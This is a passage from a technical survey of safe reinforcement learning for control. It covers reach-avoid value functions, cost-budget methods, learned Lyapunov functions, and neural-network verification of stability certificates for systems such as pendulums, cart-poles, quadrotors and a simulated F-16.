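If the target for the mass is widened to within 0.1 of $p = 1$, then $\ell = |p-1| - 0.1$ and $h = p - 1.5$. A controller that never moves the mass from $p = 0$ scores 0.9. The braking controller scores −0.1, and so does the controller that later hits the wall, because its best stopping time comes before the crash.

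Let $V(s)$ be the lowest score that any policy can achieve from $s$. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a maximum and two minima in place of a sum:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$. The innermost term is the best that can still happen. The next minimum compares this with stopping now, and the outer maximum overrides both if the present state is forbidden.

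A learning algorithm can't safely use this equation as it stands, because it may have many solutions. Suppose the mass is at rest at $p = 0$ and its motor has failed. The next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes $V = \max\{-1.5, \min\{0.9, V\}\}$. Every number from −1.5 to 0.9 satisfies it. The true value is 0.9, but an algorithm that starts with an estimate of −1 will keep that estimate, which wrongly indicates that the mass reaches the target.

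Hsu and colleagues remove the false solutions with a discount factor:

$$V(s) = \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s), h(s)\}$$

As before, we can read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at each step. If it ends, the present state determines the score. The update is now a contraction, so repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting estimate. For the mass with the failed motor, that solution is 0.9.

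This discount also gives less weight to late arrivals. In a simple case, let $\ell$ be 1 everywhere outside the target and −1 inside, with no danger nearby. A state $T$ steps from the target then has the value

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^T$$

which is negative only while $\gamma^T$ exceeds one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this means at most 68 steps, and with 0.999 at most 692. The equation gives a positive value to every state further away, although the system can reach the target from there. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact solution errs only in this direction. It may miss states from which the system can succeed, but never includes one from which it can't, and the set it finds approaches the true one as $\gamma$ goes to 1. Discounting is therefore less dangerous here than in a sum of costs, where it could make an unstable controller optimal.

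The discounting method in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2026) doesn't miss any states from which the system can succeed. It works in continuous time and multiplies both margins at time $t$ by $e^{-\eta t}$, where $\eta$ is a decay rate per second. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so the value is negative at exactly those states for every $\eta$ above zero. The method also allows for a worst-case disturbance.

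The exact result is harder to use with a network. In the simple case above, with a decay equivalent to $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, the network would have to distinguish a state 458 steps from the target, with a value of about −0.01, from a state that never leads there, with a value of zero. Li and colleagues' proof that the value changes smoothly with the state assumes that $\eta$ exceeds a constant that measures how fast nearby runs can separate. For the pendulum, this constant is 15 per second, and at that rate the margins shrink by a factor of more than three million every second. The condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

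To hold the target, Li and colleagues combine the reach-avoid controller with a second one derived from another value function. This function uses the distance from a resting region, which is the smallest region around the desired point in which the controller can keep the system despite the disturbance. It multiplies the distance at each time $t$ by $e^{\nu t}$ and takes the largest result along the run. If that result is a finite number $W$, the distance at time $t$ can't exceed $We^{-\nu t}$, so the system converges to the resting region at the rate $\nu$.

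Li and colleagues computed both functions on a grid for a simulated car with three state variables, without reinforcement learning. Grids don't scale much further, because with 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six variables. Learning raises the limit because a network needs samples only from states that the system visits. According to the survey's table, Hsu and colleagues handled up to six state variables without a model of the dynamics, and So and Fan handled up to 17.

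### A budget for the total cost

So and Fan train a policy to hold a system in the target region while keeping it out of a forbidden set. Their stage cost $c$ is zero in the target region and positive outside it. They look for the policy with the lowest total cost among those that never let the system enter the forbidden set.

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to add a penalty for violations, with a weight that someone has to choose. So and Fan introduce a cost budget $z$ instead, and train the policy to minimise

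$$\max\Big\{\max_{k\ge0} h(s_k),\ \ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} c(s_k) - z\Big\}$$

The first term is the worst danger margin during the run, and the second is how much the run exceeds its budget. If the larger of the two is zero or negative, the run is safe and within budget. The smallest budget that allows this equals the lowest cost of any safe policy.

The table compares three hypothetical policies that start from the same state. The choice between them depends on the budget. The last three columns give the quantity to minimise.

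| Policy | Worst danger margin | Total cost | $z = 6$ | $z = 9$ | $z = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, cuts a corner | 0.4 | 5 | **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Careful | −0.2 | 8 | 2 | **−0.2** | −0.2 |
| Stays far from danger, never arrives | −0.9 | 15 | 9 | 6 | **−0.9** |

With a budget of 6, the unsafe policy has the lowest score, but that score is positive, so the budget is too small. With 9, the careful policy is best, but with 20, the best policy stays away from danger and never reaches the target. The right budget is 8, the smallest for which some policy has a score of zero.

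The third policy's total is finite only because of discounting. Without it, no budget would be large enough. Because a network can't learn infinite values, So and Fan discount by 0.97 per step in all their experiments.

An ordinary Bellman equation does not fit an objective with both a maximum and a sum. The remedy is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Each step uses up some of it, and without the discount the recursion is

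$$V(s,z) = \min_a \max\big\{h(s),\ V(s', z')\big\}, \qquad z' = z - c(s)$$

Training has two stages. In the first, So and Fan give the policy the state and a random budget, and improve the policy with a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from newly collected runs. In the second, they search for the smallest sufficient budget at many sampled states and train another network to predict it. In operation, the policy chooses an action based on the state and the budget this network predicts.

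The hardest benchmark is the simulated F-16, with 17 state variables and four controls. It must settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground, inside a corridor 400 feet wide with a ceiling at 1,000 feet. Another benchmark is a simulated one-legged hopper with 12 state variables that must bring its torso to a given place without tipping over. A run counts as settled if the system is in the target region throughout the last 50 steps, which is 2.5 seconds for the F-16.

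| Training objective | Hopper: safe | Hopper: settled | F-16: safe | F-16: settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage cost only (PPO) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 92% |
| Plus danger penalty, weight 1 | 68% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| Plus danger penalty, weight 10 | 4% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Penalty weight adjusted during training (CPPO) | 72% | 9% | 83% | 1% |
| Cost budget | 83% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

So and Fan stress the comparison with CPPO on the F-16. At about the same safety rate, their policy settles from 70 times as many starting states, which indicates a much larger region of attraction. The ratio is so large because CPPO hardly settled at all in this task. The improvement over ordinary PPO with a penalty weight of 1 is real but much smaller, at 10 percentage points in settling and 17 in safety. Their policy also required no search for a weight, whereas PPO performed very poorly in both tasks when the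 weight was wrong.

The two rates are separate, so they don't give the share of runs that both settled and stayed safe. That share is at least 67% for the F-16 with a cost budget and at least 40% for PPO with a weight of 1. Some failures may be unavoidable, because So and Fan drew the starting states from a rough box that may include states from which no controller could succeed.

With a fixed budget of 1.8, the F-16 stayed safe in 86% of runs but settled in only 2%, much like the third policy in the invented example. Good results therefore depend on the network that predicts the budget.

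### Reaching the target as cheaply as possible

Many policies may reach a target safely, and an operator may want the one that uses the least energy. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the budget to this problem. They add two variables to the state: the remaining budget $z$, and a flag $y$ that changes from −1 to 1 if the system ever enters the forbidden set. The new target consists of all states in which the system is in the old target, the flag is still −1 and the budget has not gone below zero. A system that reaches this extended target has arrived safely and within budget, so a method for reaching alone is enough:

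$$V(s,y,z) = \min\Big\{\hat\ell(s,y,z),\ \min_a V(s',y',z')\Big\}$$

where $\hat\ell$ is the margin to the extended target. As before, training covers many budgets, and a search then finds the smallest one that works from each state.

On a pendulum with a motor half as strong as the one in the running example, the policy rocked the rod back and forth to reach the top. Its energy use was 35, against 92 for the best of six other policies that also always reached the top. With large random errors added to the motor torque, the figures were 133 and 150, so most of the advantage disappeared.

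These figures don't include what balancing the rod would require. The pendulum's target is the set of states in which the rod will cross the upright position within the next twentieth of a second. The rod therefore succeeds by swinging quickly through the top, and the target excludes the state in which it stands motionless there.

So and colleagues argue that no weighted sum of reward and cost can solve their problem in general, and give a small example. From start A, the system can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From start B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The best policy reaches the lower-cost goal from A and the goal from B. The reward is 10 for A's lower-cost goal and 20 for each of the other two goals. If $w$ is the weight on cost, A's lower-cost goal is optimal only for $w > 1$ and reaching the goal from B is optimal only for $w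 < 2/3$, so no single weight produces the best policy.

The example depends on its unequal rewards. If every goal earns 20, the low-cost goal is optimal from A for every positive weight, so any $w$ below 2/3 gives the right policy from both starts. More generally, suppose the system is deterministic, costs are never negative and nothing is discounted. If the reward for safe arrival exceeds the cost of the lowest-cost safe route from every start, those routes are optimal. According to So and colleagues, a reward can recover the best policy if the designer already knows that policy, but here the designer only needs to know an upper bound on its cost.

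The experiments support the method better than this example does. They tested PPO with a wide range of rewards and weights, including rewards of up to 20,000 for arrival, and no combination matched the budget method's trade-off between cost and arrival. The difficulty seems to be learning from such rewards with a discount of 0.99, even where an undiscounted reward would express the task. The other methods rarely arrived when they received a reward only at the goal, and needed an additional reward for getting closer.

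### When the same action can have different results

The budget methods assume that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If the effect can vary, a negative average score is no longer evidence that the system reliably reaches the target. For example, if half the runs score −1 and the other half fail with a score of 0.5, the average is −0.25.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask for arrival with at least a given probability, at the lowest expected cost. They set the target margin to $-M$ inside the target, where $M$ is any positive number, and the danger margin to $M$ in the forbidden set and $-M$ elsewhere. For a fixed policy, they then solve

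$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}\Big\}$$

Wherever $V$ is negative, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least $-V/M$. This objective gives the algorithm information during a run because the target margin can vary with the state outside the target, whereas expressing the probability of arrival as a reward gives information only at the end.

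Discounting makes the lower limit very pessimistic for slow runs, because a successful run of $T$ steps contributes only $\gamma^T$. If a policy arrives with probability 0.95 and takes 200 steps, the limit with $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 0.13. An operator who requires 0.9 would reject this policy, although it meets the requirement. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by an estimate of the average $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. The corrected figure may be close to 0.95, but it is an approximation and no longer a guaranteed lower limit. In their simulated tasks, the method reached the target safely more often than existing methods and at a lower cost.

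### Learning a Lyapunov function during training

A Lyapunov function falls at every step until the system is in the target, so it describes both reaching the target and staying there. Algorithms that learn a Lyapunov function during training add a second critic to represent it, and penalise the policy whenever that critic's output doesn't fall.

Earlier algorithms of this kind could use only data from the current policy, because whether the function falls depends on what the policy does. That wastes data. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, make old data usable by letting the Lyapunov function $L(s,a)$ depend on the action as well as the state. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the training loss is

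$$\max\big(0,\,-L(s,a)\big) + \max\Big(0,\ \frac{L(s',\pi(s')) - L(s,a)}{\Delta t} + \mu\Big) + L\big(s_G,\pi(s_G)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises negative values of $L$, the middle term requires $L$ to fall by at least $\mu$ per second, and the last term penalises any nonzero value at the target state $s_G$. The value at $s$ uses the recorded action, which may come from an old policy, but the value at $s'$ uses the action the current policy would take there.

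Without $\mu$, a function that is zero everywhere would have zero loss but give the policy no guidance. Including $\mu$ also means that a run that met the condition throughout would reach the target within $L/\mu$ seconds, where $L$ is the function's value at the start. The function can't keep falling once the system is at the target, so the loss never quite reaches zero. Gill and Constantiescu therefore train with $\mu$ and check the result without it. This check is weak on its own because a function with flat stretches, where the system could stop, would also pass.

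The policy's loss is the loss from soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that reuses old data, plus a weighted penalty for steps on which $L$ falls too slowly. If $L$ falls fast enough, the penalty is zero and the policy only maximises reward.

Gill and Constantiescu tested this on a simulated pendulum with ten training runs per algorithm. Their version learned faster than the four alternatives and earned the highest reward. In a sample run, it brought the rod closest to upright. Its Lyapunov function had fewer states where it failed to decrease than the Lyapunov functions of two earlier methods. They also added the same penalty to PPO to control a simulated quadrotor, which followed a path more accurately than it did with ordinary PPO.

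The higher reward suggests that, at least on these tasks, the stability condition guided learning towards good policies without lowering their return. The experiments compare rewards and sample runs, but do not measure how often the policies reach the target from many starting states. Gill and Constantiescu tuned $\mu$ and the penalty weight by hand, and they say the method still lacks a theoretical guarantee of stability.

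### Stability as the first priority

Quan proposes stabilization learning, a general programme that makes stability the primary goal and optimality secondary. It trains a policy to bring the distance to the target set to zero, and can also include forbidden states and moving targets.

The programme also covers problems outside control. Estimating a drone's position from images becomes a stabilisation problem if the goal is to drive the estimate's error to zero. Object recognition becomes one if the classifier repeatedly updates its answer and should converge to the right label even when the image is blurred. Quan reformulates 11 problems this way, including chess and a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place.

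The common form is useful for control and estimation because engineers can apply the same Lyapunov methods to both. In the other cases, the hard part is still finding a distance to the target that can be computed. In chess, the target could be the set of positions in which the opponent is checkmated, but a distance that falls with every good move would amount to a nearly perfect evaluation of the position. In recognition, the distance to the right label is available during training, but not for a new image with an unknown label. Quan presents these cases as illustrations of where the framework might apply. Writing a problem in this form does not show that a policy trained for stability would do better than one trained for reward.

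The ranking of goals also does not always separate the two approaches because, as Quan points out, a stabilising controller is itself optimal for some cost under suitable conditions. The ranking matters when the designer has already fixed a cost whose optimal controller does not stabilise the system, as with the doubling system at $\gamma = 0.2$. A designer who follows Quan's ranking would then give up some return to stabilise the system.

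### What direct training demands

All these methods need a target that someone can write down. This is easy for an altitude or an angle, but a robot that should run as fast as possible has no such target. The standard hopper task rewards forward movement and leaves the robot's position out of the state, which is why So and Fan had to put the position back in.

The designer must also choose the margins, which resembles tuning a reward. Taking a maximum compares violations directly, even if one is in feet and another in radians. For the F-16, So and Fan divide violations of the altitude limits by 200 feet, violations of the side walls by 50 feet, and violations of the limits on the aircraft's angles by 0.2 radians. Different divisors would make training concentrate on different dangers.

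Optimisation is harder too. In a sum over 200 steps, every step affects the result, but a maximum or minimum may depend on a single step, in which case changes to the rest of the run don't affect the score. A budget adds another input, and the policy has to learn what to do for many budgets that it will never use. The extra work can still be manageable, as So and colleagues trained each of their policies within four hours on one computer with four graphics cards.

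A more serious problem for safety-critical use is that the guarantees apply to exact solutions, which networks only approximate. The sign of the value indicates whether a controller succeeds, and the true value may be close to zero. The braking controller for the sliding mass has a value of −0.1, so an error of 0.2 in the critic could make this controller appear to fail. An error of the same size in the other direction could make a failing controller look safe. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat their trained policy as untrusted and have a supervisor check its actions during operation. So and Fan use no supervisor. They say it is difficult to prove anything useful about the convergence of practical deep reinforcement learning, and leave the properties of the learned policies to future work.

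## How can a trained policy be proved to reach its target?

After training, an engineer can keep the policy fixed and search for a Lyapunov function for it. If the function decreases under the policy at every state outside the target in one of its sublevel sets, the policy drives the system to the target from anywhere in that set, whatever objective it was trained for.

Training usually produces a candidate Lyapunov function, the critic. It estimates the cost still to come, which should be zero at the target and shrink during the run. But with discounting, even the exact value can rise along a successful run, as it does when the pendulum has to fall before it can swing up. The critic is also only an estimate, and a Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, including steps near the target, where the remaining cost is small. In the doubling system with $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost still to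 come from $x = 0.01$ is about 0.0004, so a critic error of 0.001, which is excellent by the standards of training, can hide the decrease.

### Letting the function rise for a few steps

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, keep the critic $J$ and train a second network $\varphi$ to correct it:

$$V(x) = |J(x)-J(0)| + |\varphi(x)-\varphi(0)| + \beta\lVert x\rVert^2$$

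The target is the state 0. Subtracting the values at 0 makes $V$ zero there, and the last term, with a small $\beta$, makes $V$ positive everywhere else.

They also ask less of $V$. It need not fall at every step, as long as a weighted average of its next $M$ values is below its present value:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x), \qquad \sigma_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i(x)\ge 1$$

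Here $x_i$ is the state $i$ steps after $x$. Another network can compute the weights $\sigma_i$ separately for each state. With $M=1$ the condition is the ordinary Lyapunov condition.

In an invented system with two state variables, each step takes $(a,b)$ to $(1.5b,\ 0.5a)$. Two steps multiply both variables by 0.75, so every run converges to zero. But if a run starts at $(0,1)$, the squared distance $V = a^2+b^2$ rises from 1 to 2.25 before it falls to 0.56, so $V$ fails the ordinary test, which requires it to fall at every step. With $M=2$ and the weights 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of $V$ over the next two steps is $0.5a^2+0.9b^2$, which is below the current $V$ everywhere except at zero.

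The condition still implies stability. If all of the next $M$ values were at least $V(x)$, their weighted average would be too, so at least one of the next $M$ states must have a lower value. We can jump to that state and repeat the argument. In their experiments on trained policies, Long and colleagues require the average to be at least 2% below $V(x)$, so each jump lowers $V$ by at least 2% and the run approaches the target. Each jump skips fewer than $M$ states. If one step can multiply the distance to the target by at most $L$, the system can't get further from the target than $L^{M-1}$ times its distance at the last jump, so small deviations stay small.

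When the weights are constant, an ordinary Lyapunov function can certify anything that the relaxed condition can. In the example, $V(x)+0.8\,V(x_1) = 1.2a^2+2.8b^2$ falls at every step, and a similar sum works for any constant weights that average 1. The relaxed condition makes the search easier because a function close to the critic may satisfy it. However, it gives a weaker safety guarantee. A run can't leave a level set of an ordinary Lyapunov function, but under the $M$-step condition it may leave for up to $M-1$ steps before it returns, and during those steps it could enter a forbidden set just outside the certified region.

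### The doubling system again

For LQR problems, Long and colleagues turn the condition into matrix inequalities. In the doubling system, the one-step version is Postoyan and colleagues' bound, which certifies stability for $\gamma$ above 0.809. Long and colleagues report that using two steps, with weights 1.54 and 0.46, lowers this threshold to 0.623, and that more steps bring it closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

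The example is weaker evidence than it looks. In a system with one state variable, $V = Px^2$ falls at every step exactly when the policy is stable, so anyone who knows the policy can certify every $\gamma$ above 1/3 with a single step. The gap between 0.809 and 1/3 arises because the inequalities don't use the optimal policy. The two-step inequalities also seem to contain a sign error. As written, they would certify the doubling system at $\gamma = 0.1$, where the optimal policy lets the state grow without limit. The figure of 0.623 is above the true threshold of 1/3, where the policy is stable, but it needs a corrected derivation. The general condition and its stability proof don't depend on these inequalities.

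### Sampled certificates for a pendulum and a cart-pole

Long and colleagues then applied the method to policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks. The first comes from Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, and uses a pendulum with the same mass, length and torque limit as the running example. In the second, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it.

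For the pendulum, certificates were trained for three policies, from PPO, soft actor-critic and TD-MPC, which learns a model and plans with it. With $M = 15$, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled test states. For the cart-pole, with $M = 20$, it held at all one million states tested for both the soft actor-critic and TD-MPC policies. The PPO policy could not be certified for the cart-pole because it failed to stabilise it from some starting states.

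Checking 10,000 sampled states is not formal verification. If the states were drawn uniformly and none showed a violation, violations could still occur on up to 0.03% of the state space, at 95% confidence. Long and colleagues also excluded a ball around the target, because trained policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it. For the cart-pole, the ball has a radius of 0.5, which is large enough to include a stationary pole leaning almost 29 degrees.

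Checking the condition at one state requires simulating $M$ steps. Anyone who can simulate 15 steps can usually simulate 200 and see whether the rod is up, so a certificate checked only at sampled states adds little information beyond the fraction of runs that reach the goal. The certificate is much more useful if a proof also covers the states between the samples.

### Proving an inequality for every state in a box

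A neural network verifier is a program that can prove that a trained policy reaches its target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, does this. α,β-CROWN computes limits on a function's value over a whole box of states at once.

The doubling system is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the action can't exceed 1 in either direction, and the policy is $u=-1.6x$, cut off at those limits. For positive $x$, this is a neural network with one hidden unit:

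$$u = -1.6x + \mathrm{ReLU}(1.6x-1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Take $V=|x|$ as the Lyapunov function. In one step it falls by

$$x - x' = 0.6x - \mathrm{ReLU}(1.6x-1)$$

The task is to prove that this is positive for every $x$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Bounding the two terms separately doesn't work. The first is at least 0.06 and the second at most 0.44, so the difference could be as low as −0.38. The verifier instead puts a straight line above the ReLU. Its input runs from −0.84 to 0.44, and the line that joins the two ends gives

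$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1.6x-1) \le 0.55x - 0.055$$

$V$ then falls by at least $0.05x+0.055$, which is never below 0.06 in the box. By symmetry, the same holds for negative states. So from every start between −0.9 and 0.9, the state shrinks until it is within 0.1 of zero. The box has to exclude the target because $V$ can't fall any further there.

In a larger network, the verifier carries such lines backwards through the layers, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. If the final bound is negative, either the lines are too loose or the condition fails somewhere in the box. The verifier then follows gradients to search for a violating state. If it finds none, it cuts the box in two and tries again, since the lines fit better on smaller boxes. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".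 If the box in the example extended to 1.1, the search would find a violating state at 1.1, which moves to 1.2.

A region of attraction is rarely a box, so the tutorial certifies the part of a box $\mathcal B$ where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. The verifier has to prove, for every $x$ in $\mathcal B$,

$$V(x)\ge\rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(x')\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x'\in\mathcal B\big)$$

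The first alternative exempts states outside the region. The second requires $V$ to fall by the fraction $\kappa$ and the next state to stay in the box.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

It may be impossible to prove that a policy trained only for reward reaches its target. Joint training therefore adjusts both the controller and the Lyapunov function. A gradient search looks for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, both networks train on those states, and this repeats until the search finds no more. The verifier then attempts the proof.

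The cycle needs a good starting point. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, obtain one from Zubov's Lyapunov function, which is below 1 exactly inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. They use the current estimate of this function to locate the edge and train on states from both sides of it. They also enlarge the training box whenever successful runs leave it.

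On a cart-pole, the counterexample cycle alone never produced a working controller. The first stage alone produced controllers that converged in every sampled run, but none passed formal verification. Every controller trained with both stages passed. The certified region was about 330 times as large as the previous best for the cart-pole, and about six times as large for a pendulum with a strong motor.

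Long and colleagues used their $M$-step condition in the same kind of training and verified the results with α,β-CROWN. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

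Three steps doubled the region for the pendulum but enlarged the other two by only about 10%, and verification took longer. This pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the sampled tests, because its motor can exert about eight times the greatest torque from gravity and so can lift the rod directly. The harder swing-up has been checked only by sampling. The verified controllers have only eight units per layer, and Long and colleagues fixed the weights $\sigma_i$ because verifying learned weights as well is still too difficult.

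### How large a system can be verified

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In the 2025 experiments by Li, Zhong and colleagues, α,β-CROWN verified systems with two variables in three or four seconds, while dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the same problems. For the cart-pole, which has four variables, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

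For a quadrotor in a vertical plane, with six variables, they could prove only that runs never leave a particular set, not that runs reach the target, and this took 58 hours. Long and colleagues certified a region of attraction for the same kind of quadrotor, but in discrete time. The continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient of $V$ by the dynamics, and straight lines approximate products poorly.

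Li, Zhong and colleagues have no proof that the trained policy reaches its target for a quadrotor in three dimensions, a system with 12 variables. More than a million simulated runs all converged, but a long enough gradient search often found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. These results are consistent because a policy may succeed even if a particular function isn't a valid certificate for it.

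*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a different kind of certificate to handle ten variables. It trains a quadrotor controller together with a contraction metric and proves that neighbouring runs converge throughout a ten-dimensional region. Training takes less than ten minutes. The proof checks extreme cases of a ten-by-ten matrix whose entries are known only to within intervals, and a theorem about such matrices reduces the number of cases from $2^{100}$ to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The guarantee applies only while the runs stay in the region. The contraction proof doesn't ensure that they do, so it doesn't yet establish a region of attraction.

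Exact verification of neural Lyapunov functions reaches six to twelve states, according to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (November 2026), which does not identify the twelve-state system. Random disturbances lower the limit. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), certificates that hold over the whole domain of a stochastic system extend to five dimensions. By comparison, So and Fan's F-16 has 17 state variables. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still call scalability the central obstacle, and *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) offers only numerical evidence for its high-dimensional examples.

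Some large systems consist of many small ones, such as a line of vehicles, and an engineer can certify these piece by piece. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each subsystem $i$ its own function $V_i$ and bounds its next value by a weighted sum of its own present value and its neighbours':

$$V_i(x_i') \le \sum_j g_{ij}V_j(x_j)$$

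If the weights in every such sum add up to less than 1, the largest of the $V_i$ falls at every step and is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. For example, if the weights are 0.7 for a vehicle itself and 0.2 for the one in front, the largest value falls by at least 10% per step, however long the line of vehicles is. This approach may not help with a humanoid, because its joints affect each other much more strongly.

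### When the value function misleads a proof

A proof on paper avoids the limits of a verifier, but it can contain mistakes. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, found one in the stability proof for an actor-critic scheme by Vamvoudakis and colleagues that several later papers had built on. The actor, which is the network that represents the policy, learns alongside the critic while the system runs. The controller adds a "robustifying" term to the action to compensate for network errors. The proof used the value function as the Lyapunov function.

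The counterexample amounts to a mass on a spring. Let $x_1$ be its position and $x_2$ its velocity, with

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1+u,\qquad c=x_2^2+u^2$$

The optimal policy is $u=-x_2$, which acts as a damper, and the value function is $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$. Its rate of change is $2x_2u$, so $V$ falls when the motor pushes against the motion and rises when it pushes along with it. The robustifying term is

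$$-\frac{K\lVert x\rVert^2}{1+\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

This term always pushes in the negative direction, so it adds energy when the mass is already moving that way. The faulty proof treated the term's effect on $V$ as negative everywhere.

For $K=3$ and $x_1=0$, $V$ rises at every velocity between about $-2.62$ and $-0.38$. The controller does fail here, because the equations have a second stable resting point at $x_1=-2.62$, where the spring balances the extra push. A mass that settles there never reaches the target, even though the actor has learned the optimal policy perfectly.

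Osinenko and colleagues see no simple fix. In general, the rate of change of $V$ is the negative of the optimal stage cost plus a term that depends on how far the policy is from the optimum. To prove that $V$ falls, an engineer needs a bound on that distance, and nobody has one in advance for a network that is still learning.

A newer approach makes the fall of the critic a constraint on learning. In *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026), the critic $V(x,\theta)$ keeps changing its parameters $\theta$ during the run. Its total rate of change has two parts:

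$$\dot V = \nabla_xV\cdot\dot x + \nabla_\theta V\cdot\dot\theta$$

If the motion of the system would make $V$ rise, the algorithm can choose a change in $\theta$ that makes the sum negative. $V$ can then fall even while the state moves away from the target. But $\theta$ has to stay in a bounded set on which $V$ is always at least some increasing function of the distance to the target, so $V$ can't keep falling unless the state eventually approaches the target. Osinenko proves convergence provided that a suitable change in $\theta$ exists at every moment of the run.

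That condition can fail even in a simple system, such as $\dot x=x+u$ with $V=\theta x^2$, the policy $u=-2\theta x$ and $\theta$ between 0.1 and 1. The policy stabilises the system at $\theta=0.75$, but at $\theta=0.1$ it is too weak and $x$ grows. While $x$ grows, $V$ can fall only if $\theta$ decreases, and $\theta$ is already at its lower limit. A set of critics may therefore contain a good one that the algorithm can't reach without first letting $V$ rise.

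Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart-pole with a known model. All 600 sampled starting states passed the tests for stabilisation and decrease, and a separate proof covers a neighbourhood of the upright position. The controller used less computing time than nonlinear model predictive control, but had a higher cost and took longer to settle. Earlier versions needed a known stabilising controller to fall back on. This one doesn't, so convergence depends entirely on the condition that a suitable change in $\theta$ always exists.

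### What a certificate takes for granted

Even a correct proof applies only under its assumptions. In the doubling system with limited action, a small change can be enough to break them. The hand calculation certified every start between −0.9 and 0.9.

| Assumption | Small departure from it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The state doubles at each step | It grows by a factor of 2.2 | A run from 0.9 escapes |
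| No disturbance | A constant push of 0.15 per step | A run from 0.9 escapes |
| The run starts in the verified region | It starts at 1.01 | The run escapes |
| The controller knows the state | The sensor reads 0.05 too high | The state settles at −0.13 |

An engineer can build a bound on disturbances into the proof. In the tutorial's version, a disturbance may raise $V$ by at most $\nu$ per step:

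$$V(x')\le(1-\kappa)V(x)+\nu$$

$V$ then ends up near or below $\nu/\kappa$ instead of at zero, and the run stays in the certified region if $\nu/\kappa$ is at most $\rho$. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train the controller and certificate for the worst disturbance within a known bound, which may depend on the state. They prove that the system enters a neighbourhood of the target and stays there. The proof does not cover gusts stronger than the bound.

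Errors in the model are harder to bound because the verifier checks only the equations it is given. Long and colleagues verify dynamics that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, which only approximate continuous motion. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) goes further and replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them. This makes verification easier, but a successful proof applies only to the network. To extend the proof to the quadrotor, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the network and the quadrotor and include it as a disturbance.

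Most of these proofs assume that the policy receives the exact state, but a real controller has to estimate velocities and angles from noisy sensors. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name partly observed and high-dimensional systems as the main barrier to using such methods more widely. A proof that includes the estimator has to treat estimation errors as extra state variables, which enlarges the system and slows verification.

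## Can a fallback controller guarantee arrival while the learned policy runs?

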